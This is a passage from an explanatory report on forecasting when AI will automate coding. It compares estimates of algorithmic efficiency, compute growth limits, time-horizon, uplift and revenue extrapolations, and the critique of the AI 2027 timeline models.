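| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5x | 2x to 37x |
| Ho and colleagues, statistical model | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison | 10x | 2x to 400x |
| MIRI, median of the levels | 16x | |
| MIRI, weighted average of the levels | 60x | |
| Ho's overall guess in 2026 | 10x | 2x to 50x |

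The ranges are wide because each method depends on a few models whose compute outsiders have to guess. Comparing just two models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain in training efficiency in a month, or more than 200-million-fold in a year.

High estimates such as MIRI's measure how quickly developers can catch up with an existing capability. One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but somebody has to train the larger model first, so it does less to make new abilities arrive sooner. Forecasters should therefore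 adjust catch-up rates before using them to predict when the best AI will reach a milestone.

Most of these figures also leave out much of the progress in post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on general text into one that reasons and follows instructions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies a more than tenfold yearly increase in effective compute by three to account for post-training, for a total above 30-fold. The threefold figure is an informal estimate from Anthropic, published without an explanation. Eli Lifland's best guess in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* was that software efficiency grew 6.3-fold a year and compute 4.5-fold, with software producing about 55% of the progress.

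*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms make running finished models about three times cheaper each year. This is separate from gains in training efficiency, but METR assumes in its model that both improve fivefold each year.

### Why algorithms are hard to separate from compute and data

Ideally, researchers would compare old and new methods by training them on the same data with the same compute. The few who have done so, at small scale, found slower progress. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) studied a public contest to train a small model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The contestants all use the same data, and Gundlach estimates that efficiency has improved about 1.6-fold a year since the original GPT-2. Including rough estimates of improvements in data raises this to about 2.2-fold.

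Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with each year's published methods on each year's public datasets. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Using both together reduced it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the period, much less than the 44-fold product of the separate gains. The result depends on the test, a set of fairly easy questions in English. One dataset rich in scientific papers and computer code did worse than its predecessor, probably because the test didn't cover those subjects.

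The line between data and algorithms is unclear. OpenAI trained GPT-2 by making many passes over a small dataset, while people who recreate it today make one pass over a larger one. Gundlach thinks much of the apparent gain from data comes from using data better in this way.

A more serious difficulty for forecasts is that some improvements raise efficiency more in larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The researchers extrapolated these trends to the largest runs of 2023 and estimated that efficiency had risen 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came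 from the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. For very small runs, the gain over the same period was only about 20-fold.

This means that S can rise without anyone inventing anything. If researchers had had no new ideas after 2017 but had trained a larger Transformer every year, comparing these models with LSTMs would show steady algorithmic progress, because the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. There would be no such progress when measured against the first Transformers. If much past progress was of this kind, C and S aren't independent, and slower growth in compute would slow measured algorithmic progress too.

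The evidence for this is suggestive. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the curve to more than 100,000 times as much compute. The study also omits reasoning models and everything else since 2023. Better data could explain some of the recent progress that scale can't, and its benefits may not depend on scale in the same way. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which can train on a lot of poor text without much harm.

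### From effective compute to the ECI

A forecaster can avoid part of this uncertainty by measuring progress in ECI points. The AI Futures Model assumes that the ECI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute. In August 2026 it fixed the line with two observations, a current ECI of 161 and a growth rate of 15 points a year:

ECI = 161 + 15 × log(C × S / E₀) / log(g)

Here E₀ is effective compute in August 2026 and g is its annual growth factor at that time. If g is 15, as in the earlier example, a tenfold increase in effective compute raises the ECI by 12.8 points. If g is 50, it raises the ECI by 8.8 points. In both cases the ECI rises by 15 points in the first year, so a milestone 30 points away takes two years at the current pace. An error in the estimate of S changes how many points each tenfold increase adds, but it doesn't change the date of the milestone as long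 as compute and algorithms keep growing as they have.

The modelers switched to showing the ECI partly because effective compute can't be defined without a measure of capability. "Three times as efficient" means reaching the same capability with a third of the compute, which requires deciding what counts as the same capability. They also doubt that a single number for training compute still determines what a model can do.

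Recent history supports that doubt. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew fivefold a year throughout. If the straight-line rule is right, software efficiency must have started improving much faster. Otherwise, the new training methods changed how many points a given amount of compute yields.

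### What could slow the growth of compute

Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, by around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Once runs stop lengthening, fivefold annual growth in compute would slow to about 3.6-fold, unless developers compensate with more chips.

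Developers have also been increasing their share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the total. Total spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world economy. Spending would have to more than double every year to keep compute growing fourfold, which would take it above $8 trillion after three more years. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop, since even flat spending keeps adding chips.

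For now, developers can still raise the money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, which the company announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. This includes $34.5 billion that lenders committed for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease. Broadcom, which benefits from the sale of these chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted the risk on the other $4.5 billion without this protection in return for a higher interest rate. By November 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. These deals show that developers can raise tens of billions of dollars, but they are weak evidence about whether developers could raise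 trillions.

Larger projects also take longer. A company can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately, but a data center takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published in 2025, estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a model and deploying it. Investors want to see results from one step before paying for the next, so the delays accumulate. With these delays, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2035, rather than around 2030 as a simple extrapolation suggests. Some builders have been much quicker than usual, including xAI, which finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days.

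Electricity is another limit. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists shortages of gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines, as well as memory chips and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. These bottlenecks kept the agency's forecast for 2030 close to the previous year's, although investment had boomed. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts five large technology companies' capital spending at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise a further 75% in 2026. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported that in November the agency still expected data centers' energy demand to roughly double by 2030.

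OpenAI's power capacity grew much faster than that, tripling in both 2024 and 2025 to reach 1.9 gigawatts. Five more years of tripling would take it to about 460 gigawatts, enough for several times as many homes as there are in the United States. Any one developer's power growth must therefore slow well before then. More efficient chips will make up part of the difference. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, demand could also be higher after 2030 if investment relieves the shortages.

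Chip supply alone doesn't rule out fivefold annual growth in training compute until 2030, but developers would have to devote an enormous number of chips to a single model. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that the chip supply in 2030 would be enough for a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP, with a range from 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. The largest runs now exceed 10^26 FLOP. Five years of fivefold growth would multiply that by about 3,000, to at least 3 × 10^29, which is within the estimated range.

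The rapid growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards its successes, could end sooner. It began as a small part of training, so developers could multiply it without buying many more chips. Suppose it uses 1% as much compute as the rest of training and grows tenfold every six months. A year later it uses as much as everything else, and soon it can grow only as fast as total training compute. Leading labs expected to reach this point within one to two years of early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

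*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, therefore predicted that the time horizon would return in 2026 or 2027 to doubling every seven months. As of November 2026, however, METR's newest doubling time was still under four months, and the ECI was still rising at its faster rate. The limit may be real but take effect later than the post predicted, or developers may have found other ways to improve their models.

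### How many years a slowdown adds

Take a milestone 30 ECI points away, which needs two years at the current pace. Suppose that growth in training compute falls immediately from fivefold a year to 2.5-fold, the rate for new chips, while algorithms improve as before. The formula above then gives these times:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Time at current pace | Time with slower compute |
|---|---|---|
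| 2x | 2 years | 2.9 years |
| 3x | 2 years | 2.7 years |
| 10x | 2 years | 2.4 years |
| 50x | 2 years | 2.3 years |

The slowdown in compute growth matters less if more of past progress came from algorithms, but the delay is longer if algorithmic progress slows too. If all progress slowed in proportion to compute, gaining the 30 points would take 3.5 years. Without the boost from reasoning models, progress would return to the old rate of 6 points a year, and the milestone would be five years away.

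Whitfill and colleagues worked out the case in which algorithms depend on compute. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that efficiency improves according to

dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β) × X^λ

where X is the computing power used for experiments, β is how quickly improvements get harder to find, and λ is how much extra experiments help. Dividing by S gives its growth rate, which is proportional to X^λ / S^β. That rate can stay constant only if S^β grows as fast as X^λ, so in the long run the growth rate of S is λ/β times the growth rate of X. If training and experiments keep their shares of a company's compute, both causes of progress then grow in proportion to total compute. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

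The derivation holds only if each doubling of training compute lengthens the horizon by the same percentage at every scale. To check this, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because models in the same family use the same algorithms. A straight line on logarithmic axes fitted the results fairly well, and its slope implies that doubling training compute alone lengthens the horizon by 37%. The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't regard the test as decisive.

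They then used OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterward. The projected date for a one-month horizon at 50% reliability moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the projected date was seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown begins. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer still.

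The estimate of a four-year delay is out of date because it started from the seven-month doubling time. At the recent pace, the best models would reach a horizon of one work month in July 2027, before the projected slowdown, so the slowdown would affect only later milestones. A horizon of one work year would arrive around August 2028 at the recent pace, or around March 2029 if the doubling time doubled at the start of 2028, a delay of about seven months. A delay of several years is still possible if the recent pace depends on reinforcement learning and ends soon, or if automation needs a horizon much longer than a year.

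The model also leaves out human and AI research labor. Adding human staff changes the result only slightly, with halved compute growth reducing horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI labor could matter much more because it might keep algorithms improving after compute growth slows, but Whitfill and colleagues assume that it won't. METR's simple model allows for this effect, and its median date for 99% automation of AI research is still 2032, even though it has compute growth dropping to twofold a year in 2030 and falling further after that.

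## Turning a trend into a date for automated coding

Nobody has measured how long a time horizon an Automated Coder (AC) needs, so even a precise doubling time doesn't give a date for AC. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their co-authors have to guess the required level on each of the three scales they have tried: the time horizon, coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work) and the revenue of the leading AI company.

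### Extending the time horizon

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published with *AI 2027* in April 2025, estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive, which is a harder target than AC. The simpler of its two methods extended METR's trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. It assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's figures of seven months for the long-run trend and 3.5 months for the trend since 2024.

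They then had to choose the horizon at which an AI could do all of an AI company's coding. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months and Lifland chose ten years. Both figures are in working time, where a year is 2,000 hours. Lifland thought six months would be enough if the horizon were measured on the company's real work, by how long the best people take to do it. He raised this to ten years for tasks like METR's, timed using METR's method. His 80% interval for the ten-year figure ran from one month to 1,200 years. These are almost 14 doublings apart, or about five years at 4.5 months per doubling.

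The two forecasters also had to choose the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to growth that slows down. The table shows the resulting dates for a March 2025 start, before any other adjustments.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
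|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

With a constant doubling time, the two thresholds give dates 28 months apart. With shrinking doublings, the difference is only eight months.

The full method added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough to count as superhuman. It subtracted about one month because companies' internal models are better than their released ones. It also accounted for AI speeding up AI research along the way, which brought both forecasters' medians to 2027.

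### Adding up the gaps

Lifland put more weight on the other method, which he and Jurkovic called "benchmarks and gaps". It began with RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. They estimated when an AI would match the score that the best human could get with eight hours per problem. Such an AI would still lack several abilities that a company's engineers have, so they estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 rate, each would take. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

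| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that affect each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to frontier AI work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Superhuman speed and low cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
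| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The resulting median dates were December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. They are earlier than the sums alone would give because they are also based on the assumption that AI would speed up its own development.

The table lets readers see where the forecasters disagree. FutureSearch's estimate of how long AI would take to learn to work without feedback was three times Lifland's, and Lifland's 80% interval ran from 0.8 to 45 months. Only the estimates for long tasks and for speed and cost were based on much data.

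The list may also be incomplete. One objection in *Comments on AI 2027* is that people are bad at judging which abilities a job requires, so they keep discovering new gaps after AI has closed the old ones. Someone replying there points out that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from what superhuman coding requires, but agrees that the history is a warning. If the objection is right, the estimates to doubt are those in the "anything else" row, which range from 3 months to almost 15.

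### Why superexponential growth dominates the result

Suppose that the first doubling of the time horizon takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The second takes 3.6 months, the third 3.24, and so on. The total time for n doublings is

t = 4 × (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9) = 40 × (1 − 0.9^n)

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks toward zero, so the total approaches but never passes 40 months, at which point the horizon is infinite. Ten doublings take 26 months, 20 take 35 months and 30 take 38 months. At a constant four months each, they would take 40, 80 and 120 months. The threshold therefore has little effect on the date. If AC needs 30 doublings instead of 20, the required horizon is about a thousand times as long, but the date is only about three months later.

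The result depends instead on how fast the doubling time shrinks. If the first doubling takes t₁ and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after t₁ / (1 − d), provided d is below 1. The next table keeps the first doubling at four months and varies d. Sixteen doublings would take an AI from a horizon of 15 minutes to one of about eight working years.

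| d | Time for 16 doublings | Infinite horizon after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 25 months | 27 months |
| 0.90 | 33 months | 40 months |
| 0.92 | 37 months | 50 months |
| 0.95 | 45 months | 80 months |
| 1 (exponential) | 64 months | never |
| 1.05 (slowing) | 95 months | never |

The data so far don't show which row is right. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, an 80% horizon that doubled every 4.5 months would have reached 5.4 hours by November 2026. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, it would have reached 12 hours. METR's newest 50% horizon, about 40 hours, suggests an 80% horizon of roughly 8 hours if the usual ratio of five to one still holds. That falls between the two projections, which reach a ten-year horizon three years apart.

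In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It put full coding automation three to five years later than the *AI 2027* models had, largely because it predicted less help from AI before that point. It still used a time horizon to set the level for AC, but the horizon now depended on effective compute instead of the calendar. The horizon's first doubling requires a certain number of powers of ten of effective compute, the second requires d times as many, and so on. If a doubling requires 0.4 powers of ten and effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the doubling takes about four months. If the yearly growth in powers of ten halves, it takes about eight months.

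This makes d even more important. When d is low, AI gets through most of the doublings while compute is still growing fast, but when d is 1, many of them fall in the 2030s, when compute grows much more slowly in the model. METR found that changing d alone could move the date of AC from 2028 to 2049. The size of the effect depends on the other settings. Plain exponential growth gave a date of 2035 with Kokotajlo's settings, which included a much shorter required horizon than some forecasters use.

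### The dispute over the curve

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the *AI 2027* timeline models. The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and answered the critique in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

One objection is that the formula t₁ / (1 − d) doesn't contain the present time horizon. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and a d of 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whether AI starts at 15 minutes or at 15 nanoseconds. The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. They argued that doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, not as time passes, so a less capable AI would have slower doublings ahead of it.

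This answers the logical problem, but in practice the date of the infinite horizon still depends entirely on t₁ and d. The forecasters had estimated t₁ from a few noisy data points and chosen d by judgment. Lifland told AXRP that the original 0.9 was a crude choice that seemed roughly reasonable. The first version also included no uncertainty about that number; Lifland added it in May 2025.

For the later model, Lifland wrote down how hard various increases in the horizon seemed to him, without knowing what his answers would imply for d, and then looked for a value of d that roughly fit them. He also gave some weight to how well the curve matched past data. His median for d became 0.92. No fixed d fully matched his answers, which implied less acceleration at short horizons and more at long ones. He expected substantial acceleration to begin at horizons of weeks to months.

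titotal also thought the forecasters had no good reason to expect this kind of curve. The faster growth since 2024 could be a temporary jump or a new, faster exponential. The forecasters agreed that the recent speedup was weak evidence and relied on two other arguments.

An AI that is better than the best programmers at every coding task, however long, would have an infinite horizon because it would succeed at tasks of any length. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon can't keep growing exponentially until then, because exponential growth would leave it finite. The forecasters allow that even such an AI might fail more often on extremely long tasks, in which case its horizon would be very large but finite.

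The other argument is that longer tasks require different skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialized knowledge, while going from thousand-year to two-thousand-year tasks mostly requires getting better at planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. These skills help with every long task and with many steps inside each one, so improving them should lengthen the horizon more than adding specialized knowledge would.

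Both arguments make it likely that the curve bends upward at some point, but neither shows that it does so before AI reaches AC. The bend could begin at horizons of a few weeks, which the best models will soon reach, or at ten years, in which case AI might automate coding while the trend is still exponential. Lifland now gives about 90% probability to superexponential growth but uses a wide range of values for d, so a forecaster could agree with him that the curve bends and still expect AC much later.

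titotal made the same point with six different curves, each of which someone could defend using METR's data. They put superhuman coding anywhere from less than a year away to never. The forecasters liked this part of the critique and agreed that the data allow many futures. They disagreed about what to do next. titotal thought that people shouldn't base life decisions on such a model and recommended plans that can survive extreme uncertainty. Lifland's answer was that people can't avoid assuming something. A person deciding whether to start law school is betting on how soon AI could do legal work, even if that person never puts a number on it.

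The most concrete result of the exchange was the discovery of a bug in the model's code. The model assumed that AI was speeding up algorithmic progress 1.1-fold at the start and would speed it up 8.5-fold once it was a superhuman coder. The forecasters meant the speedup to be 1.87-fold at the halfway point, but the code made it 3.06-fold because it interpolated between the factors themselves rather than between the amounts by which they exceeded 1 (0.1 and 7.5). When titotal ran the model backward, it implied that AI had once made research slower than it would have been without AI.

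Fixing the bug made Lifland's median for the horizon method nine months later. That fix and other corrections, many of them prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. As the forecasters pointed out, that still left a real chance of an early date. But a correction of more than two years, in a forecast that had looked only two and a half years ahead, supports titotal's complaint that the model was presented as more rigorous than it was.

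### The horizon that an Automated Coder needs

Forecasters who agree on the curve could still disagree on the threshold, meaning the level of capability required. Lifland told AXRP that uncertainty about the curve and the threshold are the two biggest limits of the time horizon method, and that people disagree wildly about the threshold.

An impressive new model can make the forecast date earlier by lowering the threshold as well as by steepening the trend. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought AC required from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months each. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5, partly because of Opus 4.6's measured horizon.

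Revising the threshold like this may be reasonable, since what an AI with a given horizon can do is evidence about what an AI with a longer horizon could do. But METR's data can't confirm the revision, because no AI has a one-year horizon.

The required horizon also depends on how reliable the AI has to be and on which tasks forecasters have in mind. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* looks at software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It puts the 90% horizon for these tasks at hours or days rather than months, much lower than the horizon at a less demanding success rate, and says the figure is very sensitive to the mix of tasks. An AI could therefore complete some projects that would take people months but fail too often on day-long ones to work unsupervised. A single horizon can't describe such an AI, so it can't mark the point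 at which a company could do without its engineers.

### Extending coding uplift

METR considers the time horizon too poorly defined to determine d precisely, and expects more direct measures such as uplift to narrow the range of dates. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added a method based on coding uplift, which is now their favorite.

The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 leaves only the benefit. At an uplift of 1x, AI makes no difference and the benefit is zero. At 1.5x the benefit is 0.5, and one doubling later it is 1, which makes the uplift 2x. The time until AC is

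T = D × log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

where D is the doubling time of the benefit, U_now is today's uplift and U_AC is the uplift when AI reaches AC.

Kokotajlo's median estimate of today's uplift is 2x, based on staff surveys, a METR experiment and other researchers' opinions. His median estimate for AC is 20x. The benefit (uplift minus 1) therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. He estimates that each doubling takes five months, so AC would arrive about 21 months after August 2026, around May 2028.

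An AI that only has to replace the engineers could still give an uplift of 20x, because AI doesn't improve evenly. By the time it can handle the last few coding tasks that people still do better, it will do most of the others far faster than they can. The full AI Futures Model gives about 32x. Kokotajlo uses a lower number because AI could do some tasks less efficiently than people and still replace them.

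The next table changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time.

| Input changed | Doublings | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today is 1.5x | 5.2 | 26 | October 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Benefit doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Benefit doubles every 10 months | 4.2 | 42 | February 2030 |
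| Uplift at AC is 10x | 3.2 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Uplift at AC is 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift at AC is 100x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |

The choice of threshold matters much less here than with time horizons. Raising it from 20x to 100x delays AC by only a year, and few people would defend a value far outside the range in the table. By contrast, Lifland's original time-horizon threshold of ten years was 80 times Jurkovic's.

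The weak point of this method is its estimate of today's uplift, especially if that uplift is low. An uplift of 1.2x is a 20% gain, five times the 4% gain at 1.04x, and this difference moves the date by almost a year. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at 4x in April 2026. These two values give dates more than two and a half years apart. Uplift is also getting harder to measure, because experiments need programmers who will work without AI, and fewer are willing to.

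The doubling time is uncertain for a similar reason. In seven months, the uplift that Anthropic's employees reported rose from 1.25x to 4x, so the benefit above 1x grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to 3.5 months because the company's newest model, Mythos Preview, was ahead of the long-term trend, and then to 5 months out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth. The doubling time is still right if the employees always exaggerate the benefit by the same factor, but it is too short if their enthusiasm is growing.

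### Why the benefit might grow exponentially

METR's simple model gives a reason to expect this pattern. Since people in that model work only on the share of tasks that AI can't do, 1 − f, the uplift is 1 / (1 − f), and 20x means that AI has automated 95% of the tasks. The benefit is then f / (1 − f). Substituting METR's formula for f gives

uplift − 1 = ((C × S) / E½)^v

where C × S is effective compute and E½ is the amount at which AI can automate half of the tasks. As long as effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, so does the benefit.

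The formula also provides a check on Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time. At METR's starting growth rate of thirteenfold a year, METR's range of 1.5 to 4.2 for 1/v implies that the benefit doubles every 5 to 14 months. Kokotajlo's estimate is at the fast end of that range, though METR's figures cover all AI research work, and coding alone may be easier to automate. This difference helps explain why METR's median date is in the 2030s. METR's milestone of 99% automation, which corresponds to an uplift of 100x, is also harder to reach.

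In METR's model, AI approaches 100% automation without ever reaching it, but in the AI Futures Model the S-shaped curve for coding levels off above 100%, by default at 105%, so AI eventually does all the coding. The benefit therefore grows faster than exponentially as AC approaches. This acceleration matters less than it does for time horizons, because growth stays close to exponential while AI is still far from AC.

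In the full model, the forecasters enter today's uplift and its growth rate instead of choosing the uplift at AC. These two inputs determine how quickly automation spreads as AI becomes more capable. The model then calculates the capability level at which AI could do all the coding and the date AI reaches it. Unlike the three-number version, it also allows for changes in the growth of effective compute.

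### Extending revenue

The August update also introduced a method based on revenue. So far, the leading AI developer's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much the leading company would be earning when it first reached AC. Linking revenue to the ECI instead of to calendar time lets the model account for slower growth in compute or faster research.

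If AC arrives when revenue is R times today's, the ECI has to rise by 15 × log₁₀(R) points by then. For example, if a forecaster expects AC at 100 times today's revenue, the ECI has to rise by 30 points, which would take two years at the current rate of 15 points a year. If the forecaster expects AC at ten times today's revenue, it would take only one year.

Anthropic's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, and the AI Futures Project reported in April 2026 that this growth had continued into the $10 billion range. Claude Code, the company's coding tool, passed $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. But the forecasters expect a slowdown, and their median estimate of current growth is five- to sevenfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 14 to 17 months instead of 12.

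Revenue is easier to observe than uplift because companies report it in dollars, but it is a much less direct measure of coding ability. A developer can earn more without improving its models, by devoting more of its chips to customers or raising its profit margin. A developer's revenue when it reaches AC is also hard to guess. A company that automated its own coding might keep the model internal for months, earning nothing from it while a competitor earned far more by selling a weaker model widely.

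### Three methods and one forecaster

The three scales track changes that happen at different times. The time horizon measures what AI can do in a test, uplift depends on how AI developers use it, and revenue depends on how much of the wider economy has started paying for it. AC is an ability milestone, so a forecast from uplift or revenue assumes that use will keep pace with ability much as it has so far. If customers adopted AI faster but the models stayed the same, the revenue method would predict an earlier AC without good reason.

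Each forecaster chooses how much weight to give each method, and the model combines the results into one distribution. They give uplift the most weight because its value at AC is clearer and its growth is closer to exponential. The time horizon is easier to measure than uplift and more closely related to coding than revenue is.

Kokotajlo guessed the inputs for each method without first working out the dates they implied. He was struck by how similar the three dates were, and became somewhat more confident in them. He also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario. Progress at 75% of the scenario's speed would bring AC in mid-2027, and progress at 60% would bring it in early 2028.

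The agreement does show that his forecast isn't merely a product of the infinite time horizon, since the simple uplift calculation doesn't use one and still gives 2028. But the three methods aren't independent, because they all use the same forecasting model, with the same projections for computing power and algorithms. An error in those projections would move all three dates together. The trends also share a cause, since an AI system that can complete longer tasks will usually speed up programmers more and attract more customers, so a single strong year steepens every trend.

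Kokotajlo also chose all the uncertain inputs. Someone who already expects AC in about two years will tend to find a one-year horizon, a 20x uplift and a moderate increase in revenue plausible, even without calculating the dates they imply. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored inputs that confirmed their views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs. The three matching dates are therefore better evidence that Kokotajlo's beliefs are consistent with each other than that AC will arrive in 2028.

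Lifland helped build the same model, but his median of January 2030 is 20 months later than the date from Kokotajlo's uplift inputs, partly because he adds time for problems that none of the three scales measures.

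## How AI-assisted research would shorten the timeline

When AI speeds up the people who develop it, the next AI arrives sooner and can speed them up even more. A forecast that extends past trends includes this feedback only as far as it has already affected the data. Allowing the feedback to grow moves the predicted date earlier, by months in some models and by many years in others. The models differ mainly in how much research speeds up when a company has far more labor but no more computing power.

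### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes a person ten hours, and AI can do half of the work almost instantly. The project then takes five hours, which is an uplift of 2x. If AI can do 90% of the work, only one hour is left and the uplift is 10x. Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law:

uplift = 1 / (1 − f + f/k)

Here f is the share of the work that AI does, and k is the AI's speed as a multiple of a person's. When k is very large, the last term is close to zero and the uplift is about 1 / (1 − f). When k is small, the AI's part still takes noticeable time, so an AI that does 90% of the work at five times human speed gives an uplift of only 3.6x.

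The law also explains why the last few tasks matter so much. Automating the first half of a ten-hour project saves five hours. Going from 98% to 99% automation saves only six minutes, but it also halves the remaining time, so the proportional speedup is the same. A few tasks that AI can't do can therefore limit a company's speedup, even if its AI does nearly everything else.

### The feedback in METR's simple model

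METR's eight-parameter model, which Thomas Kwa published in February 2026, combines Amdahl's law with an equation for research. It sets the growth rate of software efficiency, S, equal to

(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

As before, L / (1 − f) is the human labor behind each remaining task, C is computing power, and α and ζ set how much extra labor and computing power help. The exponent β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.65, the middle of Kwa's range, a tenfold increase in S cuts S's growth rate to less than a quarter of what it was, unless more labor or computing power offsets the slowdown.

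Kwa's assumptions imply an α between about 0.10 and 0.35. The table shows how much faster research would be with automation than without it for different values of α.

| Share automated | Labor uplift | Research speed, α = 0.10 | α = 0.20 | α = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 1.07x | 1.15x | 1.27x |
| 90% | 10x | 1.26x | 1.58x | 2.24x |
| 99% | 100x | 1.58x | 2.51x | 5.01x |

The automated share of research, f, follows a logistic curve as effective compute (C × S) grows. Kwa reasons that once AI does more than half of the research, each further gain in ability should automate a constant fraction of the remaining work. In the middle of his range, a 17-fold increase in effective compute raises the share from 50% to 73%, a second raises it to 88%, and a third to 95%. He estimates the share in January 2026 at 25% to 50%, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.33x to 2x.

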